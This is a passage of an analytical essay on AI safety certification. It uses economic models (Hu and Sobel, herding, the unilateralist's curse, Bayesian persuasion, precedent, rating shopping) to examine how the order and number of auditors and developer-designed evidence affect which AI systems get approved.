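So far, for any two scopes, one has been larger than the other. Suppose instead that a developer needs separate approvals for two parts of its system. One auditor's approval of the safeguards against cyberattacks lets it release the advanced cyber functions, and an approval of the biological safeguards lets it release the biological research functions. A release with only the cyber functions is neither larger nor smaller than one with only the biology functions. Economists call such options *partially ordered*. The developer may combine approvals from different auditors to release both.

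In *Getting Permission When Options Are Partially Ordered* (2025), Hu and Sobel conclude that consulting one at a time may be better or worse for the manager than consulting all at once. Their 2019 working paper contains examples of both.

The results in the working paper rest on a condition called *quasi-supermodularity*. Write x ∧ y for what two releases x and y have in common and x ∨ y for the two combined. An auditor's preferences meet the condition if, for any x and y,

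u(x) ≥ u(x ∧ y) implies u(x ∨ y) ≥ u(y),

and the same holds with > in place of ≥. Let x be a release with only the cyber functions and y one with only the biology functions. They have nothing in common, so x ∧ y is no release, and x ∨ y is a release with both. The condition then states that an auditor willing to open cyber while biology is closed must also be willing to open cyber once biology is open. Opening one part may make the other more attractive, but it must never turn approval into refusal.

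The condition holds if an auditor judges each part on its own. Suppose auditor 1 gains 2 points when the cyber functions open and loses 3 when the biology functions open, while auditor 2 gains 2 from biology and loses 3 from cyber. With both open, each auditor is 1 point worse off than with no release, so both would refuse the package. But each does better by approving the functions it gains from, whatever the other does. The developer therefore gets approval for cyber from auditor 1 and for biology from auditor 2, and opens both. It gets the same result if it asks them in turn, in either order.

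Order begins to matter when an auditor's view of one part depends on the other. In Hu and Sobel's first example of this, which the previous section told in terms of public use and internet access, both auditors like no release best. The rest of their rankings, in terms of cyber and biology, are:

- Auditor 1: cyber only, both, biology only
- Auditor 2: biology only, both, cyber only

As the previous section explained, asking both auditors at once may give the developer everything or nothing, because each will approve its own part if it suspects that the other has done the same.

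Asking the auditors in turn removes the suspicion. If auditor 1 has approved nothing, auditor 2 sees this and also approves nothing, which is the outcome it likes best. Auditor 1 foresees this, so it has no reason to approve anything either. No other sequential protocol gives the developer a better result, so here the developer would rather ask both at once.

The example in which the developer does better by consulting auditors one at a time has a different source. Its four scopes again form a single line, but auditor 2 is indifferent between some of them. Each number is the value an auditor places on a scope.

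| Scope | Auditor 1 | Auditor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the developer asks both at once, auditor 1 will name scope 0 or 2, because naming 2 is never worse for it than naming 3, and naming 0 is never worse than naming 1. Auditor 2 will name 0 or 1, since it values both at 2 points and every larger scope at 1. So the release can't go beyond scope 2.

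Now the developer asks auditor 1 first. Auditor 2 may plan to approve scope 1 if auditor 1 approves nothing, and to raise the release to scope 3 if auditor 1 approves scope 2. Auditor 2 loses no points by doing either. Given this plan, auditor 1 gets 0 points if it approves nothing and 1 point if it approves scope 2, so it approves scope 2 and the developer gets scope 3, a full release. But auditor 2 could equally well leave the release unchanged when it is indifferent, and then auditor 1 would approve nothing. Asking in turn can therefore lead to a full release, but doesn't guarantee one.

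This advantage depends on ties, where an auditor is indifferent between two options. Without ties, and under the complementarity condition, the working paper's bounds imply that simultaneous consultation yields at least π* and every sequential protocol yields at most π*. Ties may be common among real auditors, though. An auditor that checks only whether a system passes a threshold may not care which of the passing scopes the developer chooses, and may oblige the developer by approving the one it prefers.

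The complementarity condition is doubtful for safety auditors. Hu and Sobel note that it fails when one part can substitute for another and the experts prefer something in between. An auditor with a limit on total risk fits this case. Suppose that two auditors each accept a total risk of 2 per cent, and that the cyber and biology functions each add 1.5 per cent. Both auditors prefer opening one function to opening neither, and opening neither to opening both, but auditor 1 would rather open cyber and auditor 2 biology. Auditor 1 is willing to open cyber only if biology stays closed, which the condition rules out.

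The refined outcome no longer exists in this case because there is no smallest scope to pick. Cyber alone and biology alone are both equilibria, and neither is smaller than the other. If the developer asks both auditors at once, each may approve the part it prefers, and the developer can then open both, with a total risk of 3 per cent. If it asks them in turn, the second auditor sees that one part is already open and approves nothing more. A developer that wanted both parts open would therefore ask both auditors at once and hope that they failed to coordinate.

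## What if auditors can be wrong about safety?

Hu and Sobel's auditors disagree about how wide a release should be, but none of them can be mistaken about the system. Suppose instead that all auditors want safe systems and no others to be released, but their tests are fallible. If one approval is enough, each extra auditor gives an unsafe system another chance to pass. The order of consultation can also matter, depending on what auditors know about earlier refusals and whether they care about the release itself or only about the certificates they sign.

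This section uses one example throughout. In it, 80 of every 100 systems that developers submit are safe. A test passes 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and auditors' errors are independent of one another. An auditor can only approve a full release or refuse it.

### More auditors, more false passes

Suppose first that each auditor approves whatever passes its test. Under a one-approval rule, an unsafe system then wrongly passes with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, by the same arithmetic as in the introduction.

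| Auditors available | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved | Share of approved systems that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 85.6% |

The last column shows how reliable a certificate is. As the number of auditors grows, this figure falls towards 80 per cent, the share of safe systems among all those submitted. At that limit, knowing that a system is certified doesn't help the reader judge whether it is safe.

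Out of 1,000 systems, the second auditor approves 72 safe ones that the first wrongly refused, but also lets through 32 unsafe ones. The third approves only 7 more safe systems and lets through 26 more unsafe ones. The fourth and fifth together add fewer than one safe system and another 37 unsafe ones.

If refusals stay hidden and the developer is willing to try every auditor, asking them one at a time rather than all at once affects only the cost. With an unsafe system and five auditors, a developer that stops at the first approval pays for 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴, or about 3.4, audits on average instead of five. The saving is larger with a safe system, which needs only 1.1 audits on average.

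Lenders face the same problem. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that run imperfect, independent tests on the same loan applicants. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of those who pass falls.

### What a refusal tells the next auditor

Real auditors would not ignore a colleague's refusal if they knew about it. Before any test, the odds that a system is safe are 4 to 1. An unsafe system is eight times as likely to fail a test as a safe one (80 per cent against 10), so one failure cuts the odds to 1 to 2. A safe system is 4.5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one, so if the system then passes the second auditor's test, the odds rise to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent. Without the earlier refusal, the same pass would have made the probability of safety 94.7 per cent.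 The 69 per cent also follows from the counts, since 72 of the 104 systems that only the second auditor approves are safe and 32 are unsafe.

Whether 69 per cent is enough depends on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose all auditors count the release of a safe system as a gain of 1 point and the release of an unsafe one as a loss of 3. Approval is worthwhile only if the probability that the system is safe is above 75 per cent. At 69 per cent, the second auditor should refuse even though its own test came out well. A third auditor that hears of both refusals can work out that the second would have refused in any case, so it learns only that the first auditor's test failed and refuses too, a pattern economists call herding.

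Herding helps here. A single failed test ends the search, so the chance of a false pass stays at 20 per cent however many auditors there are. The drawback is that 10 per cent of safe systems never reach the market. Per 1,000 systems, herding scores 720 − 3 × 40, or 600 points, compared with about 397 if five auditors each go by their own test alone. If an unsafe release lost only 1 point, auditors would approve a system they thought at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. A second auditor would then approve a system that passed its test despite one earlier refusal. A third would not approve after two refusals, because even if the system passed its test, it would be only 22 per cent likely to be safe.

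A developer therefore has a reason to keep quiet about refusals. This works only up to a point, because being asked at all is evidence that somebody else may have said no. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, works this out for a seller who visits buyers in random order, where no buyer knows how many others the seller has already tried. If a system of a given quality meets a refusal with probability r at each visit, its chance of reaching any particular one of n auditors is

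(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) / n.

With two auditors, a safe system reaches a given auditor with probability (1 + 0.1)/2, or 55 per cent, and an unsafe one with probability (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90 per cent. An auditor that finds the developer at its door should therefore lower its starting estimate from 80 per cent to

(0.8 × 0.55) / (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 71 per cent.

A pass then raises the estimate to 91.7 per cent, the reliability given for two auditors in the table above. This estimate is right on average, but the auditor applies it to every case. If it knew that it came second, its estimate would be only 69 per cent and it would refuse. With five auditors, being asked lowers the starting estimate to 57 per cent, but a pass still raises it to 85.6 per cent, above the 75 per cent bar.

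Secrecy works here only because the order is random. If everyone knows that developers try a certain auditor first, any other auditor can infer from a developer's visit that the first auditor refused.

*Finding a Good Price in Opaque Over-the-Counter Markets* (Zhu, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about sellers of financial assets. It adds that a seller who returns to an earlier buyer gets a worse price, because returning shows that the seller has few alternatives left. Hu and Sobel's repeated-rounds protocol depends on return visits, but these do no harm in their model because the auditors have nothing to learn.

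### Deciding for the case that counts

When the developer asks two auditors at once, neither can see whether the other has refused. But suppose an auditor cares about whether the system goes on the market, regardless of who approves it. Its answer then matters only if the other auditor refuses, so it should decide as if the other has refused. If the other auditor approves every system that passes its test, a refusal means the system failed that test, and the estimate after the system passes the deciding auditor's own test is again 69 per cent.

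Hu and Sobel's auditors also choose their answers for the case in which those answers count. In their model, an auditor can infer nothing about the system from being in that case, whereas here it is evidence that the system is less safe.

At a bar of 75 per cent, the two auditors can't both follow their tests, because each would then do better to refuse. One auditor can follow its test while the other always refuses, which earns the same 600 points as before. Or both can approve about 96 per cent of the systems that pass their tests and refuse the rest at random. This makes the other's refusal slightly weaker evidence, so each auditor's estimate is exactly 75 per cent. It earns 577 points, barely more than the 576 they would get if both followed their tests.

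Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, use this reasoning to compare simultaneous and sequential votes. Their voters choose between two options, hold private information and care about the result. When an option needs every vote to win, a simultaneous vote and a sequential vote in any order have essentially the same equilibria. This applies to a one-approval rule because the system stays off the market only if every auditor refuses. Each auditor decides as if all the others refuse, so learning that the earlier ones did refuse doesn't change its decision. The theorem holds even if the auditors have different aims and some have better tests than others.

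Dekel and Piccione also find that it can be best for some voters to ignore their own information. With five auditors and a bar of 75 per cent, one would follow its test and four would always refuse. If the developer first asked the auditor that follows its test, and it refused, an observer might suspect that the other four had copied its refusal. They warn that such patterns can be misleading, since the outcome is the same when everyone votes at once.

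The equivalence holds only for two options, a limit that matters a great deal for AI releases. If a limited release is also possible, an auditor's answer could be decisive in more than one way, and the auditor could tell from earlier answers which was likely. Other limits apply when a release needs, for example, two approvals out of three. In that case, if one auditor has better tests than the rest, it matters who refused as well as how many did. Early voters can also pass on information that would be lost in a simultaneous vote. In one of Dekel and Piccione's examples, the first of three voters votes no only on the worst of three possible findings, the other two respond to that no by also voting no, and the group does better than it could in any simultaneous vote.

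Their voters also communicate only by voting. Auditors who could show one another their test results might not need this reasoning. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the auditors will play. It doesn't support Hu and Sobel's similar-sounding equivalence result, either. Hu and Sobel see no formal connection between the two results, because their experts have no private information.

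A more practical worry is that people find the reasoning hard. In a voting experiment reported in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), between 50 and 80 per cent of subjects behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received. They mainly struggled to learn from an event that they had to imagine. An earlier version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), reports that the mistake persisted despite experience and hints. Professional auditors may do better, but this is still a reason to doubt that the two arrangements are equivalent in practice. When auditors are consulted one at a time, the second can hear about an actual refusal and doesn't have to imagine it. If two auditors consulted at the same time both fail to imagine a refusal, they will both follow their tests, and the chance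 of a false pass rises from 20 to 36 per cent.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe what happens when a whole group skips this step. Each member wants what is best for everyone, can launch an initiative alone, and acts on their own unbiased estimate of its value. The decision therefore depends on whoever overestimates that value the most. If p is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that somebody in a group of N launches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the false-pass formula when p is 0.2.

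Their agents have numerical estimates, while the auditors above have only a pass or a fail, so the agents can respond by raising the threshold for going ahead. When the initiative's true value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should go ahead at any estimate above zero. The best threshold is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four. An auditor that estimates risk on a scale could also adjust its threshold, and would not have to choose between ignoring its test and refusing at random.

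Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can manage such calculations, and suggest norms that require less calculation, such as a majority vote. Even a rule that the tallest member decides alone would remove the curse. This agrees with the example, where one auditor acting alone earns 600 points and two that both follow their tests earn 576.

The curse works in reverse when any member can block an initiative, as with vetoes in the UN Security Council. If five auditors all had to approve a system, only 59 per cent of safe systems would pass.

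Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise an objection from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong, and many other advances began with someone who ignored the majority. They suggest that strong pressure against acting alone may have offset the curse in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, takes up their concession about history. I find the objection weak for auditors, because the pressure on an auditor chosen by the developer is more likely to favour approval.

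### An auditor that answers only for its own certificate

An auditor may care less about the release than about the certificates it signs, because its reputation or legal liability depends on them. It then has no reason to base its decision on the case in which every other auditor refuses, since signing for an unsafe system harms it even if a competitor would have signed too.

There are two auditors, each with its own test. The table gives one auditor's estimate of the probability that a system is safe after the system passes that auditor's test. The other auditor approves any system that passes its test.

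| How the developer asks | Auditor cares about the release | Auditor answers only for its own certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | 69% | 94.7% |
| In turn, and this auditor knows it is first | 69% | 94.7% |
| In turn, and this auditor knows it is second | 69% | 69% |
| In turn, in an order the auditors don't know | 69% | 91.7% |

Whether auditors are asked at once or in turn makes no difference if they care about the release, but a large difference if they care only about their own certificates. With five auditors of the second type and a bar of 75 per cent, an unsafe system has a 67 per cent chance of a false pass if they are asked at once, and a 20 per cent chance if they are asked in turn with all refusals visible. Dekel and Piccione make the same distinction between elections, where the whole electorate decides the outcome for everyone, and models of herding, where each person's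 action decides that person's own outcome.

Akkar's buyers also care only about their own purchase, and when refusals are hidden they can do a lot of damage collectively. On the point scale above, the total per 1,000 systems falls from 600 with one auditor to 576 with two, 506 with three and 397 with five. Releasing every system untested would earn 200, and the total falls towards that figure as the number of auditors grows. Akkar proves in general that adding buyers eventually destroys the whole value of screening unless some test result can occur only for good assets. If such a result exists, a large market can sort good assets from bad ones perfectly, at least when buyers coordinate on the most selective equilibrium. It is hard to think of a test result that only a safe AI system could produce.

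Better tests don't necessarily help either. Suppose the auditors discover that they have been accidentally recording one pass in eleven as a failure, and they correct the error. The test now passes 99 per cent of safe systems and 22 per cent of unsafe ones. With one auditor, the correction raises the result from 600 to 660 points. With two auditors and hidden refusals, it lowers the result from 576 to 565. The second auditor was already passing nearly all the safe systems that the first had failed by accident, so the correction adds only 8 of them. It also lets through 6 more unsafe ones, which lose 3 points each. In Akkar's terms, stronger good news always helps in a market with two possible test results, but stronger bad news eventually hurts.

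Akkar also asks how a regulator should limit what buyers know, and concludes that a buyer should accept only if it would still accept after everyone else had refused. This rule would make an auditor that cares only about its own certificates behave like one that cares about the release.

Having more auditors may not be harmful if the developer knows whether its system is safe and must pay for each attempt. Akkar describes a related model by Chen, Ekmekci and Lauermann, in which an informed organiser looks for one favourable vote among voters who care about the outcome. With many voters, the result is close to what they would choose with full information, because the organiser keeps looking if a favourable vote would be right and gives up if it would be wrong.

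Auditors that answer for their own certificates would also prefer to be consulted first, because 94.7 per cent of the systems the first auditor approves are safe, compared with only 69 per cent of those the second approves after a refusal. In Broecker's credit market, a bank that charges the same interest rate as its rivals always has an incentive to undercut them, because the lower rate improves the average quality of its own borrowers. This incentive may be weaker if screening is costly. Morrison and Vulkan (2004), in *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening*, find an equilibrium in which all banks charge the same rate when extra screening becomes steadily more expensive. Gorton and He (2005), in *Bank Credit Cycles*, point out that a bank's private information about borrowers can harm its rivals by leaving them with the borrowers it did not want.

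### When auditors make the same mistakes

All these figures assume independent errors, although auditors who run the same tests will often miss the same faults. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that in half of all cases every auditor gets the same result, and that in the other half their results are independent. For three auditors, this gives:

| | Independent | Same result half the time | Always the same result |
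|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems approved, one approval needed | 49% | 34% | 20% |
| Safe systems approved, one approval needed | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |
| Unsafe systems approved, all three needed | 0.8% | 10.4% | 20% |

Shared errors make shopping less rewarding, but they also make extra auditors less useful. Under a one-approval rule, a safe system that one auditor wrongly refuses is less likely to be passed by another. If all three must approve, a false pass is thirteen times as likely when half the results are shared as when the tests are independent. Disagreement between auditors is still as bad a sign as before, because in this simple model they can disagree only in the independent half of cases. A system that passes after a known refusal therefore still has a 69 per cent chance of being safe.

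Auditors' errors can also overlap less than they would if they were independent. Suppose each of five auditors specialises in different dangers and misses a different fifth of the unsafe systems. Each auditor still has a false-pass rate of 20 per cent, but every unsafe system now has exactly one auditor that will pass it. A developer that needs only one approval will always find that auditor if it keeps looking. If all five had to approve, no unsafe system would get through.

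## What if the developer controls what each auditor sees?

In the previous section, the auditors ran their own tests. If the developer chooses the tests instead, it can improve its chance of approval without hiding or falsifying any results. When it wants approval from several auditors, releasing the evidence in stages works at least as well as publishing it all at once, and sometimes better. These findings come from *persuasion models*, in which one side designs the evidence and the other side knows the design, sees the result and updates its beliefs correctly. A later section discusses how much control real developers have over their auditors' access.

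### A test that is just convincing enough

Suppose a developer has 240 systems, of which 120 are safe, but nobody yet knows which. An auditor approves a system if it is at least 80 per cent likely to be safe. Without evidence, the auditor refuses them all. With a perfect test, it approves the 120 safe ones.

The developer can get more systems approved by using a less accurate test. If the test passes every safe system and a quarter of the unsafe ones, 150 systems pass, of which 120 are safe. That is exactly the 80 per cent the auditor requires, so it approves all 150 even though it knows about the flaw. No other test can get more systems approved, because at least four in five approved systems must be safe and there are only 120 safe ones.

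Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this model in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor who wants to convince a judge. The auditor reasons correctly, but the test leaves it no better off than if it had refused every release. A bar of 80 per cent means that an unsafe release does four times as much harm as a safe one does good, so the harm from the 30 unsafe releases equals the benefit from the 120 safe ones.

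The developer in this example has to choose a test in advance and publish whatever comes out. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) describes an applicant that can't design the test. It pays for a steady stream of public results and decides only when to stop. It applies for approval as soon as the evidence reaches the evaluator's bar, and gives up if the evidence gets too bad. When research is free and delay does the applicant no harm, it gives up only on hopeless cases, and the outcome is the same as if it had designed the test.

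When research is expensive, the developer gives up sooner. Suppose it abandons a system once the probability of safety falls to 20 per cent. The probability starts at 50 per cent and ends at either 20 or 80, and both endings are equally likely because fair evidence can't shift the probability on average. Of 240 systems, the auditor then approves 120, including 24 unsafe ones, and the developer abandons 120, including 24 safe ones.

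This applicant makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. If the evaluator can instead send it back for more evidence, the evaluator will insist on a higher standard, and the applicant will give up earlier because it expects to need more research. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides gain if the evaluator commits in advance to a somewhat lower standard than this. They compare these arrangements with stages in the history of American drug regulation. A 1938 law led to the regulator's power to ask for more evidence, and amendments in 1962 made it possible to fix standards before research starts.

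When research is free, it is best for the evaluator to commit to a standard, because this forces the applicant to find out the truth. When research is expensive enough, society does better if the applicant decides when to stop, because the applicant then abandons fewer good products. "Society" here means only the applicant and the evaluator combined, so the comparison leaves out accidental harm to people whose interests the evaluator doesn't represent.

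### One announcement or several

*Persuasion with Multiple Actions* (Khantadze, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2024) extends the model to several receivers who see the same public evidence. In the main model, each approval is valuable in itself, so the sender wants as many as possible. This would fit a developer whose auditors each controlled access to a different country. Each receiver considers only its own decision and can't reverse it later.

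In their simplest example of this, two auditors judge the same fact. One approves at 60 per cent and the other at 80. The table gives the number of approvals for the 240 systems above.

| What the developer does | Lenient auditor approves | Strict auditor approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, aimed at the lenient auditor | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One test, aimed at the strict auditor | 150 | 150 | 300 |
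| Two tests, lenient auditor decides after the first | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Best tests if the strict auditor must decide first | 150 | 150 | 300 |

In the third row, the first test passes all 120 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones. The lenient auditor approves these 200, because 60 per cent of them are safe. The developer then puts the same 200 through a second test, which catches 50 of the unsafe ones. The strict auditor approves the remaining 150, because 80 per cent of them are safe.

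Releasing the evidence in stages therefore gets the developer 50 more approvals than a single test would, all for unsafe systems. The strict auditor loses nothing, but the lenient one has approved 50 systems that the second test shows to be unsafe, and it can't withdraw its approval. If it could do so when new results came in, the developer's advantage would disappear.

A staged release is never worse for the developer than a single announcement, because the developer can publish everything at the first stage. Khantadze and colleagues prove that it is strictly better if and only if a single announcement gets the developer less than it could get by speaking to each auditor in private. The developer can let an auditor who hears too much from the common announcement decide first, on less evidence, and let one who hears too little decide last, after seeing more. In the example, the lenient auditor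 hears too much, and the staged release does as well as private conversations would.

When all the auditors want the same things to be true, the best order starts with the auditor that is easiest to persuade. Hu and Sobel's repeated-rounds protocol, by contrast, starts with the largest demand. No one shares evidence in their model, so an early approval cannot conserve any.

The advantage depends on how the auditors' questions are related. If both auditors judged the same fact by the same standard, one announcement would suit both. If they judged unrelated facts, the developer could still publish everything at once, because evidence meant for one auditor would be irrelevant to the other.

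When auditors' requirements conflict, however, a staged release can win more approvals than a single announcement. Suppose one auditor approves only if the system obeys its operator in an emergency, and the other only if it overrides the operator. Each possibility is 50 per cent likely, and each auditor must be at least 80 per cent sure before approving. After a single announcement, at most one of them can approve. With a staged release and a fixed order, the developer can expect 1.156 approvals on average.

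The developer gets an average of 1.25 approvals if it can wait for the first result before choosing whom to ask. The first test makes one of the two possibilities 80 per cent likely, and the developer goes to the auditor that this result convinces. It then runs a second test, which has a one-in-four chance of convincing the other auditor. Khantadze and colleagues point out that this also describes a sender that produces no evidence and only chooses when to approach each receiver as news arrives from elsewhere. A sender that can choose its timing freely can always do as well as it would in private, provided that each receiver cares about a single yes-or-no fact.

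These gains mostly disappear under the approval rules that matter most for certification shopping. If one approval is enough, and the two auditors have bars of 60 and 80 per cent, the developer aims its test at the lenient auditor and gets 200 systems released. Staging adds nothing, because the evidence for a system still has to reach 60 per cent at some point, and that can happen for at most 200 systems.

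If every auditor must approve, Khantadze and colleagues find that staging doesn't help the sender either, as long as the auditors think ahead. Like Dekel and Piccione's voters, the first auditor considers only the case in which its vote matters, which is when all the later auditors approve. Under majority rule, staging can help. In an example with three receivers, two want a fact to be true and one wants it to be false, and a staged release raises the chance of winning a majority from 62.5 to 71.4 per cent. The sender first wins over the more easily persuaded of the two who want the fact to be true, then runs a second test that satisfies one of the remaining two receivers whatever the result.

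All of this assumes that auditors update correctly. A developer facing a single auditor that does so gains nothing by splitting up the evidence. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver that moves only part of the way from its old belief to the correct new one, and find that the sender often gains from presenting evidence in sequence. Suppose an auditor always moves halfway, starting each time from its current belief. One conclusive test raises that belief from 50 to 75 per cent, short of a bar of 80 per cent. A second conclusive test of the same fact raises it to 87.5 per cent. A developer may also need a sequence because no single test achieves what the developer wants. Ni, Shen and Tang (2023), in *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, note that a sender with only a few feasible experiments can sometimes do better by choosing each one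 based on the result of the last.

### When the experts supply the evidence

Much of the literature on "sequential persuasion" studies a different situation, so its results can easily mislead a reader who is thinking about applicants. In Li and Norman (2021), *Sequential persuasion*, experts who each have their own interest in the outcome design the experiments, and a separate decision-maker acts on the findings. An AI regulator that hears from the developer's auditor and then from a consumer group's would be such a decision-maker. Li and Norman's example is the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, in which an economist for each side analysed the same data and reached very different conclusions.

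They find that experts who present their experiments in sequence never produce a more informative outcome than experts who present them simultaneously. If there are only two possible states of the world, such as safe and unsafe, the sequential outcome is always either less informative or equally informative. With more than two states, it may be impossible to say which outcome is more informative.

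The reason resembles what happened to auditor 1 in Hu and Sobel's five-scope example when the developer visited each auditor once. An expert can add evidence but can't remove what others have added. An expert who would like to reveal a little may therefore stay silent, because revealing a little would prompt the next expert to reveal a lot. When all the experts present at once, they can't respond to each other, so they don't have this reason to stay silent.

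Adding an expert who speaks first never makes the outcome less informative, but adding one who speaks later can, because the earlier experts may hold back in anticipation. Rounds of rebuttal achieve little, and every expert except the first might as well speak only once. Li and Norman concede that this sounds odd as a description of a court case, and explain that their model puts no limit on how much a single argument can convey.

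So a staged procedure helps the applicant when the applicant supplies the evidence, and tends to hurt the decision-maker when rival experts supply it. These results are compatible because the first involves a single sender who adjusts its evidence to each receiver in turn, while the second involves one receiver and several senders who worry about one another.

### When a second opinion makes the first one worse

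Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* shows that a decision-maker who only wants the truth can be worse off when she is able to consult more experts. The experts in this model all know the truth. Some are honest and the others always want the highest possible action, and she can't tell which is which.

The simplest version has three equally likely states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, which can stand for a system that deserves no release, a limited release or a full release. The decision-maker picks a point on this scale, and her error is the squared distance from the right answer. Suppose nine in ten experts are honest. If she can consult only one, an honest expert tells her the truth and a biased one always recommends a full release. Her average error is then 0.14, compared with 0.67 without advice.

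Suppose instead that the developer asks for a second opinion whenever it might teach her something. She assumes that only an honest expert would recommend no release or a limited release, so she asks again only after hearing "full". Consider a biased expert assessing a system that deserves no release. If he says "full", she will probably consult an honest colleague and learn the truth, so he has only an 18 per cent chance of getting away with it. If he says "limited", she believes he is honest and stops asking.

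She would expect this, so she could no longer trust a report of "limited". In the equilibrium that remains, honest experts tell her only whether the system deserves any release. Her average error rises to 0.17, even though she now has two experts and consulting them is free. The error rises only if at least about 87 per cent of experts are honest. Below that, two vague reports are better than one precise report, and if fewer than half of experts are honest, precise reports remain possible.

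Thordal-Le Quement calls this the curse of manyness and describes two more curses. Lower consultation fees can hurt the decision-maker, because a high fee lets her stop credibly after one opinion. More trustworthy experts can also hurt her, because a biased expert then has more to fear from the next one. In a version with two experts and a continuous scale, honest experts can divide the scale into at most 2/β categories, where β is the share of experts who are honest. The maximum is three categories if 60 per cent are honest and two if 70 per cent are.

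All three curses come from the experts' wish to prevent another consultation. In an online appendix, Thordal-Le Quement has the decision-maker consult everyone at once instead. No report can then affect how many experts she hears from, and the curses disappear. With two experts in the three-scope example, the precise reports are an equilibrium again, and the average error drops to 0.02. On the continuous scale, each honest expert becomes more precise as the number consulted rises. With 90 per cent honesty, a lone honest expert reports exact values over the lowest 76 per cent of the scale, and when two are consulted, each honest expert does so over the lowest 91 per cent.

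Consulting auditors all at once wastes money if the first report would have settled the question. In the appendix's calculations for two experts, consulting them one at a time does better when between half and two-thirds of experts are honest and each consultation costs at least 0.015, about 18 per cent of the value of perfect information. An AI audit may well cost less than that relative to what is at stake, which would favour consulting auditors all at once. However, every expert in the model has perfect knowledge, so the model can't be used to compare a captured auditor with a mistaken one.

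### When each approval becomes a precedent

The order of applications can matter even with full information and a single authority that doesn't act strategically. *Optimizing the application order under precedent-based decision-making* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2025) models an authority that rules on each application as it ruled on the most similar earlier one. Applications range in quality from 0, which the authority must reject, to 1, which it must approve.

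Suppose a developer has two systems, of quality 0.6 and 0.4. If it submits the 0.6 system first, the nearest precedent is 1, so the authority approves it. The 0.4 system is then closer to 0.6 than to 0, so the authority approves that too. If the developer submits the 0.4 system first, the nearest precedent is 0, so the authority rejects it. The 0.6 system is then closer to 0.4 than to 1, so the authority rejects that too.

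Argenziano and Gilboa prove that a developer that wants everything approved should always submit something that would currently pass, and that no other order would get anything more approved. With enough intermediate versions, the developer can win approval for much lower ones. After approving 0.4, the authority would approve 0.25 and then 0.15, because each is closer to the last approval than to 0. The remedy in this model is to add rejected precedents, which a developer has no reason to supply while it still has something that would pass.

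The problem becomes much harder if the applicant wants some applications to fail, for instance because it submits them on behalf of people it doesn't want to succeed. Finding the best order is then NP-hard when quality has several dimensions, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that having several authorities would make forum shopping possible, but they don't analyse it. If auditors treated one another's certificates as precedents, a developer could presumably start with the most lenient auditor and cite its approval to the others.

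The table sets out who controls the evidence in each model.

| Model | Who knows the truth at the start | Who designs the evidence | Which procedure favours whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and Ottaviani | nobody | the kind of test is fixed; the applicant decides when to stop | a single request favours the applicant when research is cheap; a standard fixed in advance then favours the evaluator |
| Khantadze and colleagues | nobody | the applicant | stages can favour the applicant when each approval has its own value or a majority decides; no gain if all must approve and auditors think ahead |
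| Li and Norman | nobody | the experts | simultaneous presentation tends to favour the decision-maker |
| Thordal-Le Quement | the experts | the experts, through what they report | simultaneous consultation gives the decision-maker better reports; asking in turn saves her fees |
| Argenziano and Gilboa | everyone | nobody; the authority follows precedent | submitting the strongest cases first favours an applicant that wants every approval |

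## Do fees and hidden refusals make certificates less reliable?

Fees and hidden refusals can both make certificates less reliable. A developer that can hide refusals may publish only the most favourable of several honest verdicts. A fee that depends on approval gives the auditor a reason to pass a system that failed its tests. The damage is smaller when customers, insurers and courts understand the market, because they can then allow for some of what the developer leaves out, though rarely all of it.

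### Choosing among honest verdicts

Bond issuers have paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, so payment alone doesn't explain why an upward bias appeared only in the years before the 2008 crisis. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) trace the bias to the growing complexity of the assets. In their model, each agency makes an honest forecast that is right on average, but the issuer shops for ratings by publishing only the forecasts it likes, and investors take those at face value.

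The table shows why complexity matters, using the example of a system with a true accident risk of 3 per cent. Each auditor's estimate is right on average, and the developer publishes only the lowest one. The table gives the average published risk when the auditors' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1 percentage point.

| Estimates obtained | Published risk, errors of 0.1 point | Published risk, errors of 1 point |
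|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 2 | 2.94% | 2.44% |
| 5 | 2.88% | 1.84% |
| 10 | 2.85% | 1.46% |

Precise auditors nearly agree, so the developer gains little by choosing among them. If auditors are imprecise, it can halve the published risk by asking ten and publishing the lowest estimate, even when all ten report honestly. Better measurement would reduce this bias, but stricter rules on auditors' honesty wouldn't. Readers could also correct for it if they knew how many estimates the developer had obtained. For example, they would add 1.16 points to the lowest of five estimates.

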